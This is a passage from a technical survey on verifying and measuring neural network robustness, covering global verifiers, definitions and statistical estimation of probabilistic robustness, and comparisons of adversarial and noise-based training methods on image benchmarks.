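In the image-network tests, "global" robustness covers only pairs of inputs in a small box around one chosen image, where no pixel differs from that image by more than 12/256, or about 0.05. An ordinary local proof for the box would be enough to show that every input in it gets the same class. SABRE's property adds a limit on how far a score can move between two nearby points in the box. SABRE's advantage was greatest on the ACAS Xu problems, which use larger domains taken from the ranges in the original benchmark.

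### How large a network can be

The table compares the largest networks for which each verifier has produced results. It covers the verifiers discussed here, and others may exist.

| Verifier | Property | Largest network | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex (2017) | Bounded output change | A few dozen nodes | A large domain |
| Twin-network encoding (Wang and colleagues, 2022) | Bounded output change | 5,824 neurons | The whole domain |
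| Marabou-based verifier (Athavale and colleagues, 2024) | Asymmetric confidence | Up to 50 neurons | The whole domain |
| VHAGaR (2024) | Minimal margin for each class | 2,077 neurons | The whole pixel space |
| TwoSafe (Athavale and colleagues, 2026) | Both confidence forms | 500 ReLUs | The whole domain; part of it for ACAS Xu |
| SABRE (Fukuda and colleagues, 2026) | Bounded output change | 9,518 neurons | A small box around one image |
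| Local verifiers | Same class near one input | Thousands of neurons | A small ball around one input |

The figure for local verifiers is Athavale and colleagues' rough estimate. Global verifiers seem to have matched it in neuron count only by accepting loose bounds or small input regions for the largest networks. Wang and colleagues' bounds cover the whole domain but may be three times too large. SABRE's proofs for its largest networks cover only small boxes, which makes those problems closer to local verification. The largest network in the table with guarantees about classes over a whole domain is VHAGaR's, with 2,077 neurons, and VHAGaR's bound was sometimes higher than the margin of any real image.

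Nobody has run all these verifiers on the same problems. Athavale and colleagues note that global robustness has no standard set of benchmarks, unlike local robustness, which has an annual competition. Without shared benchmarks, it is hard to tell how much of the progress comes from better methods and how much from easier networks or smaller domains.

For now, an engineer who needs a guarantee over a whole domain has to choose a small network and train it to be easy to verify. This is realistic where the hardware already limits the network's size, as on wearable sensors or the fast chips that sort particle collisions at CERN. For a large image classifier, certifying each answer at run time is more practical, because each certificate requires analyzing only one run.

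## What does probabilistic robustness promise?

Probabilistic robustness guarantees that a small change to the input rarely alters the answer. It is a weaker alternative to verifying a whole network in advance or certifying each answer at run time. Researchers use the term for several definitions, and Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees* that it doesn't make clear what is random.

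The definitions below share two symbols. δ is a random change to an input, drawn from a stated noise distribution, and κ is the share of failures that the definition tolerates. (κ is not the error rate α of randomized smoothing, which is the chance that a certificate is wrong.)

### Random changes to one input

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, measure the probability that a random input from a chosen distribution violates a property. If the inputs are noisy copies of one fixed input x₀ and the property is that the class stays the same, the requirement is

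Pr over δ [F(x₀ + δ) = F(x₀)] ≥ 1 − κ.

Only δ is random here. This single-input form relaxes local robustness, which allows no exceptions.

Suppose δ is spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5 in the one-dimensional example. At x₀ = 1.2, the class flips if δ is below −1.2, which has a probability of 0.3/3, or 10%. The input 1.2 therefore passes at κ = 0.1, although it is not locally robust at radius 1.5. In general, the flip probability is (1.5 − |x₀|)/3 within 1.5 of the boundary and 0 further away.

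Webb and colleagues object that a yes-or-no verifier doesn't measure how robust a network is once a counterexample exists. The inputs 1.2 and 0.3 both fail the local definition, but their flip probabilities are 10% and 40%. A flip probability of exactly 0 does not quite guarantee local robustness, though Webb and colleagues treat it as the classical, fully verified case. The class of the input −1.5 flips only if δ is exactly 1.5, which has probability 0 but still violates local robustness.

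*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses the same form and bounds the probability that the predicted class's logit stays above a given rival's. It reports certified radii up to about 75% larger than a worst-case method's, with "at least a 99.99% confidence". This means that at least 99.99% of the noise leaves the class unchanged, but some change within the larger radius may still flip it. The radii are larger because the method proves a weaker claim.

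### Averages over many inputs

A claim about a whole model has to combine the results for different inputs. One way is to draw the input x at random too, from a data distribution D, and measure

Pr over x and δ [F(x + δ) = F(x)].

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, calls this average total statistical robustness. Mu and Lim's "tower robustness" is the same average with the true label in place of F(x). Another way is to count the inputs that pass the single-input form:

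Pr over x [ Pr over δ [F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)] ≤ κ ].

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) uses this share, also measured against the true label. With true labels, a network can misclassify an image and still pass the test for it if it classifies nearly all the noisy copies correctly.

If x is spread evenly from −10 to 10 in the example, the average flip probability is 3.75%. At κ = 0.1, 12% of inputs fail, namely those within 1.2 of the boundary. For 15% of inputs, some change of up to 1.5 can flip the class.

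Neither summary determines the other. Suppose a faulty sensor always reads too low, by an amount spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. The average flip probability rises to 5%, but the share of inputs that fail at κ = 0.1 falls from 12% to 7%. All the failures now lie on the positive side of the boundary, where they are more concentrated. Mu and Lim prefer the average partly because it has no κ, which they see as an extra parameter that needs its own justification and makes papers harder to compare.

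### Random pairs of inputs

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from pairs instead. They object that local and global robustness both forbid even very unlikely failures. Their replacement is

Pr over x and x′ [ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − κ.

Two inputs are drawn independently from D, and the probability is taken only over pairs that fall within ε of each other. The outputs for these pairs must usually satisfy a Lipschitz bound k. This pairwise form relaxes global robustness but still compares two runs of the network, so Mangal and colleagues propose checking it by self-composition.

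The definition covers numerical outputs, not classes. The example's logits satisfy it with k = 1 for every pair, including pairs on opposite sides of the boundary. For classes, we can require F(x) = F(x′) instead of the Lipschitz bound. In the example, if x and x′ are drawn independently, 3.9% of close pairs then get different classes. If x′ is x plus uniform noise, the figure is 3.75%, the same as the average flip probability. The first figure is higher because inputs near 10 or −10 have fewer neighbours inside the range, so independent draws produce slightly more of their close pairs in the middle, where the boundary is.

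That difference is trivial in one dimension, but with images the two sampling methods produce very different pairs. No two MNIST test images are within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 of each other, so the data set contains no examples of the pairs the definition is about. The result therefore depends entirely on a mathematical model of D. Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard distribution if the real one is unknown, but a standard distribution over pixels may produce mostly meaningless noise.

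The table applies each form to the example with ε = 1.5.

| Form | What is random | What it relaxes | Result on the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single input (Webb and colleagues; Weng and colleagues) | δ | Local robustness at x₀ | At 1.2, the class flips with probability 10% |
| Average over inputs (Zhao; Mu and Lim) | x and δ | The share of locally robust inputs | The class flips with probability 3.75% |
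| Share of inputs that pass (Robey and colleagues) | x and δ | The share of locally robust inputs | 12% fail at κ = 0.1, and 15% have some change that flips the class |
| Pairs, adapted to classes (Mangal and colleagues) | x and x′ | Global robustness | 3.9% of close pairs disagree |

Relaxing a property also changes the evidence needed to refute it. If κ is above 0 and the noise is continuous, no finite number of flips can refute any of the probabilistic forms, because a finite set of points has probability 0. The pair form is still a hyperproperty, as Mangal and colleagues describe it, but no longer a 2-safety property. Testing can only provide statistical evidence against it.

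### What happens at the decision boundary

The impossibility proof for plain global robustness would still apply if the single-input form were required at every input. Suppose that κ is below ½, the noise is uniform over the ε-ball, and the domain is connected. Let q(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that the network assigns to class A.

1. If F(x) = A, then q(x) is at least 1 − κ, which is more than ½.
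2. If F(x) is any other class, then q(x) is at most κ, which is less than ½.
3. Moving x slightly moves the ball slightly, so q changes gradually. Between an input of class A and an input of another class, it must pass through ½, which neither of the first two steps allows.

So any classifier that uses more than one class fails the single-input form at some input. In the example, the flip probability rises to 50% at the boundary.

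The averaged and pair forms avoid the problem because they allow a certain fraction of failures, which can occur at inputs near the boundary, so the classifier doesn't have to abstain. In the example, it answers every input and noise flips 3.75% of its answers, whereas a system that certifies each answer at radius 1.5 abstains on 15% of inputs.

Because every input gets an answer, users get no warning when noise could easily change it. The inputs 0.1 and 9 both get the answer A, although noise would flip the answer for 0.1 in 47% of cases.

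### Random changes and chosen changes

An attacker can choose δ instead of drawing it at random. At 1.2, random noise flips the class one time in ten, but an attacker who knows where the boundary is can flip it every time by subtracting 1.5.

The gap is far larger for images. Robey and colleagues study two classes whose inputs form round clouds in d dimensions, with noise spread evenly over an ℓ2 ball, and find the best linear classifier. The extra error from requiring robustness shrinks towards 0 as d grows for any κ above 0, but does not shrink at κ = 0, which requires protection against essentially every change. They present this as an advantage, since protecting against 99% of changes barely reduces accuracy in high dimensions.

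Probabilistic robustness is easy to satisfy in high dimensions because random noise hardly moves an input towards the boundary. For a linear classifier, only the part of δ that points straight at the boundary matters. In d dimensions that part is typically about ε/√d, because the noise is spread across all directions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so it passes at κ = 1% if its distance from a flat boundary is more than about 0.04ε, whereas local robustness requires the full ε. Even a κ of one in a billion requires only about 0.11ε. In the one-dimensional example, passing at κ = 1% requires a distance of 1.47, or 98% of ε.

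Making κ smaller therefore does little to turn a guarantee against noise into one against attacks. Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but Robey and colleagues' results show a similar gap. For 88.55% of CIFAR-10 images, their network correctly classified at least 99% of randomly changed copies. An attack with the same ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 0.71%.

Some attackers do use random noise. Weng and colleagues cite work in which random noise fooled Google's image recognition service. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes such unsophisticated attackers among the threats that probabilistic robustness measures. But κ, like α, limits only the success rate of a single attempt. An attacker who tries ten independently perturbed copies of the input 1.2 has a 65% chance of at least one flip.

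### When nobody knows the noise distribution

Probabilistic robustness depends on the noise distribution. With the faulty sensor that always reads too low, the flip probability at 1.2 is 30% instead of 10%, although no error exceeds 1.5 in either case. Wang and colleagues argue that the real distribution is rarely known and that the usual choices, such as Gaussian or uniform noise, are only illustrations.

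In work first published in 2025, they propose considering a set of possible distributions and reporting the lowest probability of a correct answer under any of them. They prove that this probability is never higher than ordinary probabilistic robustness under any distribution in the set, and never lower than robustness against the worst single change. If the set contains every distribution within the radius, it equals robustness against the worst single change, because one of these distributions always produces that change.

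Suppose the sign of x always gives the correct class in the example, and the set contains every distribution on changes of up to 1.5. If the noise may depend on the input, it can push every input within 1.5 of the boundary into the wrong class, and the score is 85%. If all inputs must have the same noise distribution, the worst case shifts them all by 1.5 in one direction, and the score is 92.5%. With evenly spread noise, it is 96.25%. An assessor no longer has to pick one distribution, but still has to decide which distributions belong in the set and whether they may depend on the input.

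In one test on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, a network kept its correct answers on 97% of uniform and 95% of Gaussian changes. Under the distribution that Wang and colleagues' program found, it kept 76%, and under AutoAttack 0%. (These percentages exclude images that the network misclassifies without noise.)

The true minimum may be lower than 76%, because the program searches only mixtures of Gaussian distributions and can miss the worst one. In another of the paper's results, where only the mixing proportions could depend on the label, the program found a distribution that reduced the score for the same network and radius to 65%. The search that produced the 76% could have chosen that distribution too, since it allowed the noise to depend on both the image and its label. The true minimum is therefore at most about 65%, and an assessor who wants a cautious figure can treat the program's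 output only as an upper limit on the minimum.

Wang and colleagues' "global" robustness measures are averages, over the data, of scores at individual inputs, so they do not establish the two-run property.

### The case for failure rates

Advocates of probabilistic robustness reply that many hazards involve no attacker. Weng and colleagues list data rounding, preprocessing and background noise, and Wang and colleagues add vibration and temperature drift. For such hazards, a network that fails on one change in a billion may be good enough, and rejecting it for those rare failures would be wasteful. Webb and colleagues' example is a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train a perfectly robust one, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether its network is safe enough to use.

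Safety engineers already use such measures. Zhao explains that they usually rate a system that runs continuously, such as flight control software, by its failures per unit of time. For a system that acts only when needed, such as a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, they use the probability of failure per demand. Standards such as IEC 61508 set acceptable levels according to how critical the system is. Zhao therefore links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety and reliability.

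This is a good argument for measuring failure rates, but κ would have to be very small. If a camera network processes 30 images a second and noise flips 1% of its answers, there are 1,080 flips an hour. At one in a million, there would still be a flip about every nine hours. Not every flip would cause an accident, because a safe system has backups and other checks. Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system and that there is still no rigorous method for deriving a claim about the system from a network's robustness figures.

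Backups help only if their errors are independent. Suppose three sensors measure the value 1.2 with independent noise, and the system takes a majority vote. The flip probability falls from 10% to 2.8%. If the noise instead comes from a temperature drift that affects all three sensors equally, it stays at 10%. The average for one network is the same in both cases, so engineers also need to know how errors are related across sensors and over time.

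Rare failures may also be the most harmful ones. A pedestrian network could have an excellent average but fail mostly at dusk, when accidents are more likely. Webb and colleagues suggest that the chosen distribution could give more weight to damaging failures, but the result would then no longer measure how often failures occur. Reporting the rate separately for dusk seems clearer. Zhao also lists measures that focus on the worst part of the noise, such as conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst share of changes. At the input 1.35, 5% of all changes flip the answer, but half of the worst tenth do. Such measures show more about bad cases, but they still depend on the noise distribution.

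### Claims about noise and claims about attackers

Probabilistic robustness suits a claim such as "sensor noise will change fewer than one in a million answers", as its advocates argue. A worst-case proof would also support the claim, but requiring one could rule out a network that meets the target. The evidence should be an average over the inputs the system will receive, with noise measured on the actual sensor. This average does not tell a doctor whether scanner noise could have changed one patient's result. For that, the single-input form has to hold for that patient's scan.

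The critics are right when the goal is to ensure that nobody can get malware past a filter by changing the malware slightly. The failures that matter here are the ones an attacker looks for, however rare they are under random noise. The same applies to a face recognition lock or a content filter that people can test as often as they like.

"Similar loan applicants rarely get different decisions" is a claim about pairs, so the pair form, adapted to classes, can express it if D describes the real applicants. That guarantee may be enough for a bank that monitors its overall consistency, but it doesn't protect an applicant in one of the exceptional pairs.

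Many systems need both probabilistic and worst-case evidence. For example, a car's vision system has to work in rain and in the presence of stickers designed to cause errors. A measured failure rate can support the claim that it works in rain, but the claim that it withstands the stickers needs a worst-case guarantee that covers the changes they make to the image.

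## How is probabilistic robustness measured and trained for?

The simplest way to measure probabilistic robustness is to draw random noise, run the network on each noisy input and count the failures. This works for any network and any noise that a computer can generate. But the rarer the failures, the more runs it takes to estimate how often they occur.

### Counting failures

Suppose an engineer tests n noisy copies of an input and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were κ, this would happen with probability (1 − κ)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below κ, the engineer needs this probability to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3/κ tests. That is about 30,000 tests without a failure for a rate of 1 in 10,000, and about three billion for a rate of 1 in a billion.

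In the one-dimensional example, noise spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5 flips the class of the input 1.4997 with probability exactly 1 in 10,000. A test with 30,000 noisy copies will contain three flips on average, but 5% of such tests will contain none, and the engineer will then wrongly claim that the flip rate is below 1 in 10,000.

A few failures do not rule out the claim, but they raise the number of runs it needs, to about 47,000 with one failure and 63,000 with two. In general, the probability of seeing at most k failures in n runs at a true rate of κ is

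Σ C(n, i) κⁱ (1 − κ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n runs. Mu and Lim use this exact test because common approximations become unreliable when the rate is close to 0. They also point out that Robey and colleagues judged each image by only 100 noisy copies. With so few, an image with a true failure rate of 2% has a 40% chance of passing a test that allows 1%.

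### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Webb and colleagues estimate very small failure rates with multilevel splitting, a method that goes back to 1951. They score how close each noisy input comes to failing by subtracting the logit of the original class from the largest rival logit. An input fails if its score is at least 0.

1. Draw 10,000 noisy inputs and compute their scores.
2. Keep the 10% with the highest scores, and set the level at the lowest score among them.
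3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take its score below the level.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches 0. Then multiply together the shares kept in each round.

At the input 1.4997, the noisy inputs cover a range 3 units wide. The survivors cover a range of 0.3 units after one round, 0.03 after two and 0.003 after three. Of the inputs in this last range, 10% lie below 0 and are misclassified. The estimated probability of misclassification is therefore 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, although the method never had to sample an event rarer than 1 in 10 at any step.

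Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties that a formal verifier could settle. The network violated 172 of them, and splitting found a violation of each, while plain sampling missed the eight rarest even with ten billion samples. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds and a plain sampling run about 3 minutes. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with two million parameters.

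Webb and colleagues also used the method to track a digit classifier's robustness during certified training for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Robustness improved at radii of 0.1 and 0.2, but at 0.3 it began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data.

A splitting estimate provides a weaker kind of confidence than the 95% above. The estimate is correct on average if the inputs in each round are perfect random samples from above the level, but the small random steps only approximate such samples. Webb and colleagues support their figures with error bars from 30 repeated runs, and with plain sampling where failures are common enough to count. Close agreement between runs shows that the method is repeatable, but all 30 runs can agree on an estimate that is too low if the random steps never reach an isolated pocket of failures.

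Any failure the method finds is real, and anyone can check it by running the network. If the method finds none, it stops once the estimated probability of failure falls below a chosen limit (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in the digit experiment) and reports 0, which does not prove that no failures exist.

### Bounds without a confidence level

An analytic bound on the failure rate follows from known properties of the network and the noise, so it is not subject to sampling error. For example, a Lipschitz certificate guarantees that noise with norm below a certified radius cannot change the class, so the failure rate is at most the probability that the noise's norm is at least that radius.

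In the example, the certified radius at input 2 is 2. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 reaches a length of 2 with a probability of about 0.006%, which is therefore an upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate is half of this, because only negative noise can flip the class. The 99.99% in Weng and colleagues' certificates is also a conservative bound.

This simple bound usually fails for images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image has a typical ℓ2 length of 2.8, far beyond the usual certified radii. Almost none of that length points towards the decision boundary, but the bound must cover the case where all of it does.

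Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, prove a bound based on the training loss instead. They express it with entropies, but most of the terms cancel, leaving

failure rate ≤ (average loss under noise) / (smallest loss that any failure can have).

The loss here is cross-entropy, −ln of the softmax value of the correct class. On a misclassified input, that value is at most ½, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. At the input 1.2 in the example, the average loss under noise of up to 1.5 is 0.33, so the bound on the failure rate is 48%, although the true rate is 10%.

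This bound is of little use as a certificate. Proving a rate below 1 in 10,000 would require an average loss below 0.00007, and for a real network that average still has to be estimated by sampling. The paper uses the bound to justify a training method, since lowering the average loss raises the guaranteed robustness.

### What "global" means in *Get Global Guarantees*

Mu and Lim's tower robustness averages over both inputs and noise, so it is global over the data distribution, not over every possible input. A network could fail on every input in a region without affecting the score if real data almost never fall there.

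Mu and Lim compute limits on this average in two stages. They first apply the exact test to each image, at a tolerated failure rate κ and an error rate α, and record the share P of images that pass. They then prove that tower robustness is at least

(1 − κ)(P − α)/(1 + α).

The factor 1 − κ appears because an image that passes correctly may still fail on a share κ of its noisy copies. Subtracting α accounts for images that pass by chance. The derivation seems to contain a sign error, because the denominator should be 1 − α. The published bound is still valid but looser than necessary. With the default of 0.1 for both κ and α, the published bound cannot exceed 74% even if every image passes, while the corrected formula could reach 90%.

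One comparison covers six training methods, evaluated on the 10,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, Robey and colleagues' method had the highest lower bound, at over 90.6%. Standard adversarial training came second, at slightly above 80%. A network trained for worst-case certificates had one of the lowest bounds. The 90.6% bound is higher than the default values of κ and α allow, so it must come from smaller values.

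A simpler way to get a guarantee of this kind is to take one noisy copy of each test image and count how many the network classifies correctly. With 10,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the true average is at most 1.2 percentage points below the measured share, at 95% confidence. This method needs no κ and gives a tighter bound than the two-stage method at its default settings. Both methods assume that the test images are a fair sample of future inputs.

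### Training between the average and the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered inputs. Adversarial training searches for the most harmful change to each training input and minimises the loss there. Robey and colleagues' probabilistically robust learning aims for a middle ground between the two. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as minimising the conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst fraction κ of random changes. When κ = 1, this is the average loss over all random changes, and as κ approaches 0, it approaches the worst-case loss.

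For the input 1.2 in the example, whose correct class is A, the average loss is 0.33 over all the noise and 0.77 over the worst tenth. The single worst change gives a loss of 0.85. So the method penalises this input much more heavily than training on the average loss would.

If the objective, the average loss over the worst share κ of changes, is below 0.69 at an input, then the failure rate at that input is below κ. Every failure has a loss of at least 0.69, so if a share κ or more of the changes caused failures, the average would be at least 0.69.

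In practice, training has to estimate the worst share from a limited number of randomly perturbed copies of each input. When inputs have thousands of dimensions, even the worst of these copies is usually mild compared with what an attacker can find. So although the objective lies between average-case and worst-case training in theory, the trained network may still be close to an average-case one.

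### Does adversarial training already do the job?

PRBench is a benchmark that compares training methods by their probabilistic robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models on seven data sets, using ten network designs and 13 training methods. The table shows their results for one design on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03 or 0.12 (about 8 and 31 of the 255 brightness levels). The noise scores in the fourth and fifth columns cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying them by clean accuracy gives the last two columns, the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both without noise and on a random noisy copy.

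| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Noise score, 0.03 | Noise score, 0.12 | Right both times, 0.03 | Right both times, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform random noise | 94.2% | about 0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Conditional value at risk | 89.9% | about 0% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 88.7% | 61.4% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 86.1% | 82.4% |
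| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.6% | 44.8% | 99.6% | 94.7% | 87.2% | 82.9% |

PGD training finds harmful changes by taking repeated small steps that increase the loss. Zhang and colleagues added a variant, KL-PGD, that looks for the changes that most alter the network's softmax values. AT-PR, a form of adversarial training designed for probabilistic robustness, trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of other adversarial examples around it.

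Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free" and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate training methods. The noise scores support this view, especially at 0.12, where adversarial training scores about 95% and the two methods based on random noise score about 70%.

But leaving out misclassified images favours networks that make many mistakes. Zhang and colleagues argue that resisting noise while giving a wrong answer is not meaningful robustness. That is a good reason to count these images as failures, as they do when measuring accuracy under attack, rather than drop them. If the images are counted as failures, the ranking at 0.03 reverses. The ordinary network classifies 92.6% of images correctly both with and without noise, compared with 83.5% for the PGD network, because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy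 by 11 points and raises the noise score by only two.

This probably explains why Mu and Lim ranked Robey and colleagues' method above adversarial training while PRBench ranks it below. Tower robustness includes the misclassified images. In the table, the network trained on conditional value at risk classifies 88.7% of images correctly both times at 0.03, which is also more than the PGD network does.

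At a radius of 0.12, adversarial training has a real advantage over training with uniform noise. However, a network trained with Gaussian noise was level with the PGD network at this radius, getting 79.6% of images right both times, and had 93.3% clean accuracy. When the test noise was also Gaussian, at the same setting of 0.12, the PGD network was ahead again by 77% to 66%.

Methods designed for probabilistic robustness do not clearly outperform adversarial training where both are strong. KL-PGD has higher clean accuracy than AT-PR and slightly higher accuracy under attack, and each pass through the data takes 27 seconds instead of 160. Training with random noise is the fastest, at 3 seconds per pass, the same as ordinary training.

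Zhang and colleagues also report that methods based on random noise have a smaller gap between training and test robustness. For PGD training, they give a gap of 11.4 points at 0.03. This cannot refer to the noise score, because the test score is 99.6% and the training score can be at most 0.4 points higher. The figure would make sense if it counted misclassified images as failures.

### Probabilistic adversarial training

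In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a method that changes how training searches for harmful inputs and how much weight it gives each one. The search starts from random noise and takes 100 steps, ten times as many as the PGD training they compare it with. Each step adds a little more noise, moves the image towards the original and increases the network's loss. Training gives an altered image with loss f a weight proportional to e^(−0.001f), so images with higher loss count slightly less.

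The method was tested on two data sets and two network designs, with 100 noisy copies of each image. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The table compares the method with PGD training. Accuracy under attack is measured with the Carlini–Wagner attack at 8/255. The noise scores exceed clean accuracy, so they again seem to leave out misclassified images.

| Data set and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Noise score, 0.1 | Noise score, 0.2 |
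|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.0% | 44.9% | 95.3% | 77.0% |
| | Probabilistic | 82.4% | 30.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | PGD | 76.5% | 44.3% | 95.6% | 80.0% |
| | Probabilistic | 78.3% | 29.9% | 96.0% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD | 54.5% | 21.2% | 89.3% | 46.9% |
| | Probabilistic | 53.5% | 14.9% | 90.8% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | PGD | 49.6% | 22.0% | 92.1% | 59.0% |
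| | Probabilistic | 50.0% | 16.0% | 92.3% | 67.1% |

At a noise scale of 0.1, the gain over PGD training is 0.2 to 1.5 points. The gain is much larger at a scale of 0.2, but there the best of the other forms of adversarial training trails the new method by only 0.3 to 3.5 points. A network trained with the new method also loses 27% to 33% of the accuracy under attack that PGD training achieves, which the paper calls a "nominal decrease".

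It is also unclear how much the weights contribute. Two images whose losses differ by 10 get weights that differ by only 1%. Yet removing the weights lowered the noise score at 0.2 by 3.1 points for the larger network on CIFAR-100 and made no difference for the smaller one. The paper reports no spread over repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The results only partly support the idea of a middle ground. Training with random noise keeps nearly all the clean accuracy but gives no protection against strong attacks. Probabilistic adversarial training has clean accuracy 11 to 21 points below that of ordinary training, which is about the same as PGD training, and it protects less against attacks than PGD training does. Adversarial training already gives most of the benefit against heavy noise. When the noise is light, a network trained on samples of that noise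 classifies more inputs correctly than an adversarially trained one and takes far less time to train. Much of this evidence comes from one group at the University of Warwick, and all of it concerns small images.

### When the inputs drift

An estimated failure rate applies only to the distribution that produced the samples, and a very small rate can change greatly when that distribution changes slightly. If a sensor ages and its noise grows by 10%, from 1.5 to 1.65, the failure rate at the input 1.4997 rises from 0.01% to 4.6%, a more than 450-fold increase. The original 30,000 runs cannot reveal this increase because they were sampled with the original noise.

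A test's 5% error rate holds only for one look at the data. If an engineer repeats the test every day during operation and stops at the first pass, the chance of a false pass is much higher.

Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) address this problem for robots in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*. Their controller predicts how each movement will affect the robot's safety, and leaves a margin in case the prediction is wrong. They want the smallest margin that the error rarely exceeds. The controller's choices affect the next observation, so the data are not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

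Their test keeps a running score of evidence, which starts at 1. To show that the error exceeds a margin less than 10% of the time, one version works as follows:

1. After each step in which the error stays within the margin, multiply the score by 1.05.
2. After each step in which the error exceeds it, multiply the score by 0.55.
3. Accept the margin once the score reaches 20.

If the risk were always 10% or more, the score could not rise on average, and the probability that it ever reached 20 would be at most 5%. This holds however often the engineer looks, even if the observations are not independent. The score needs 62 steps without an excess to reach 20, compared with 29 for a fixed test. Larger factors would reduce this to 29, but a single excess would then set the score to 0 permanently, so Trakas and colleagues average the scores from several choices of factors.

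However, a certificate only shows that the risk was below the limit at some point in the past. Using it for the next step requires a further assumption, separate from the test, about how much the risk can have risen since. For example, an engineer who tolerates a 10% risk might certify at 8%, but this is safe only if the risk rises by no more than two percentage points.

The same test could monitor a classifier's failure rate, but checking a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still take about 30,000 observations, and the sensor may change in the meantime. The classifier's operator may also never learn that noise changed an answer, whereas a robot measures its prediction error one step later. Rerunning the network on each input with simulated noise would help detect a change in the inputs, but not a change in the sensor's noise unless somebody measured that noise again.
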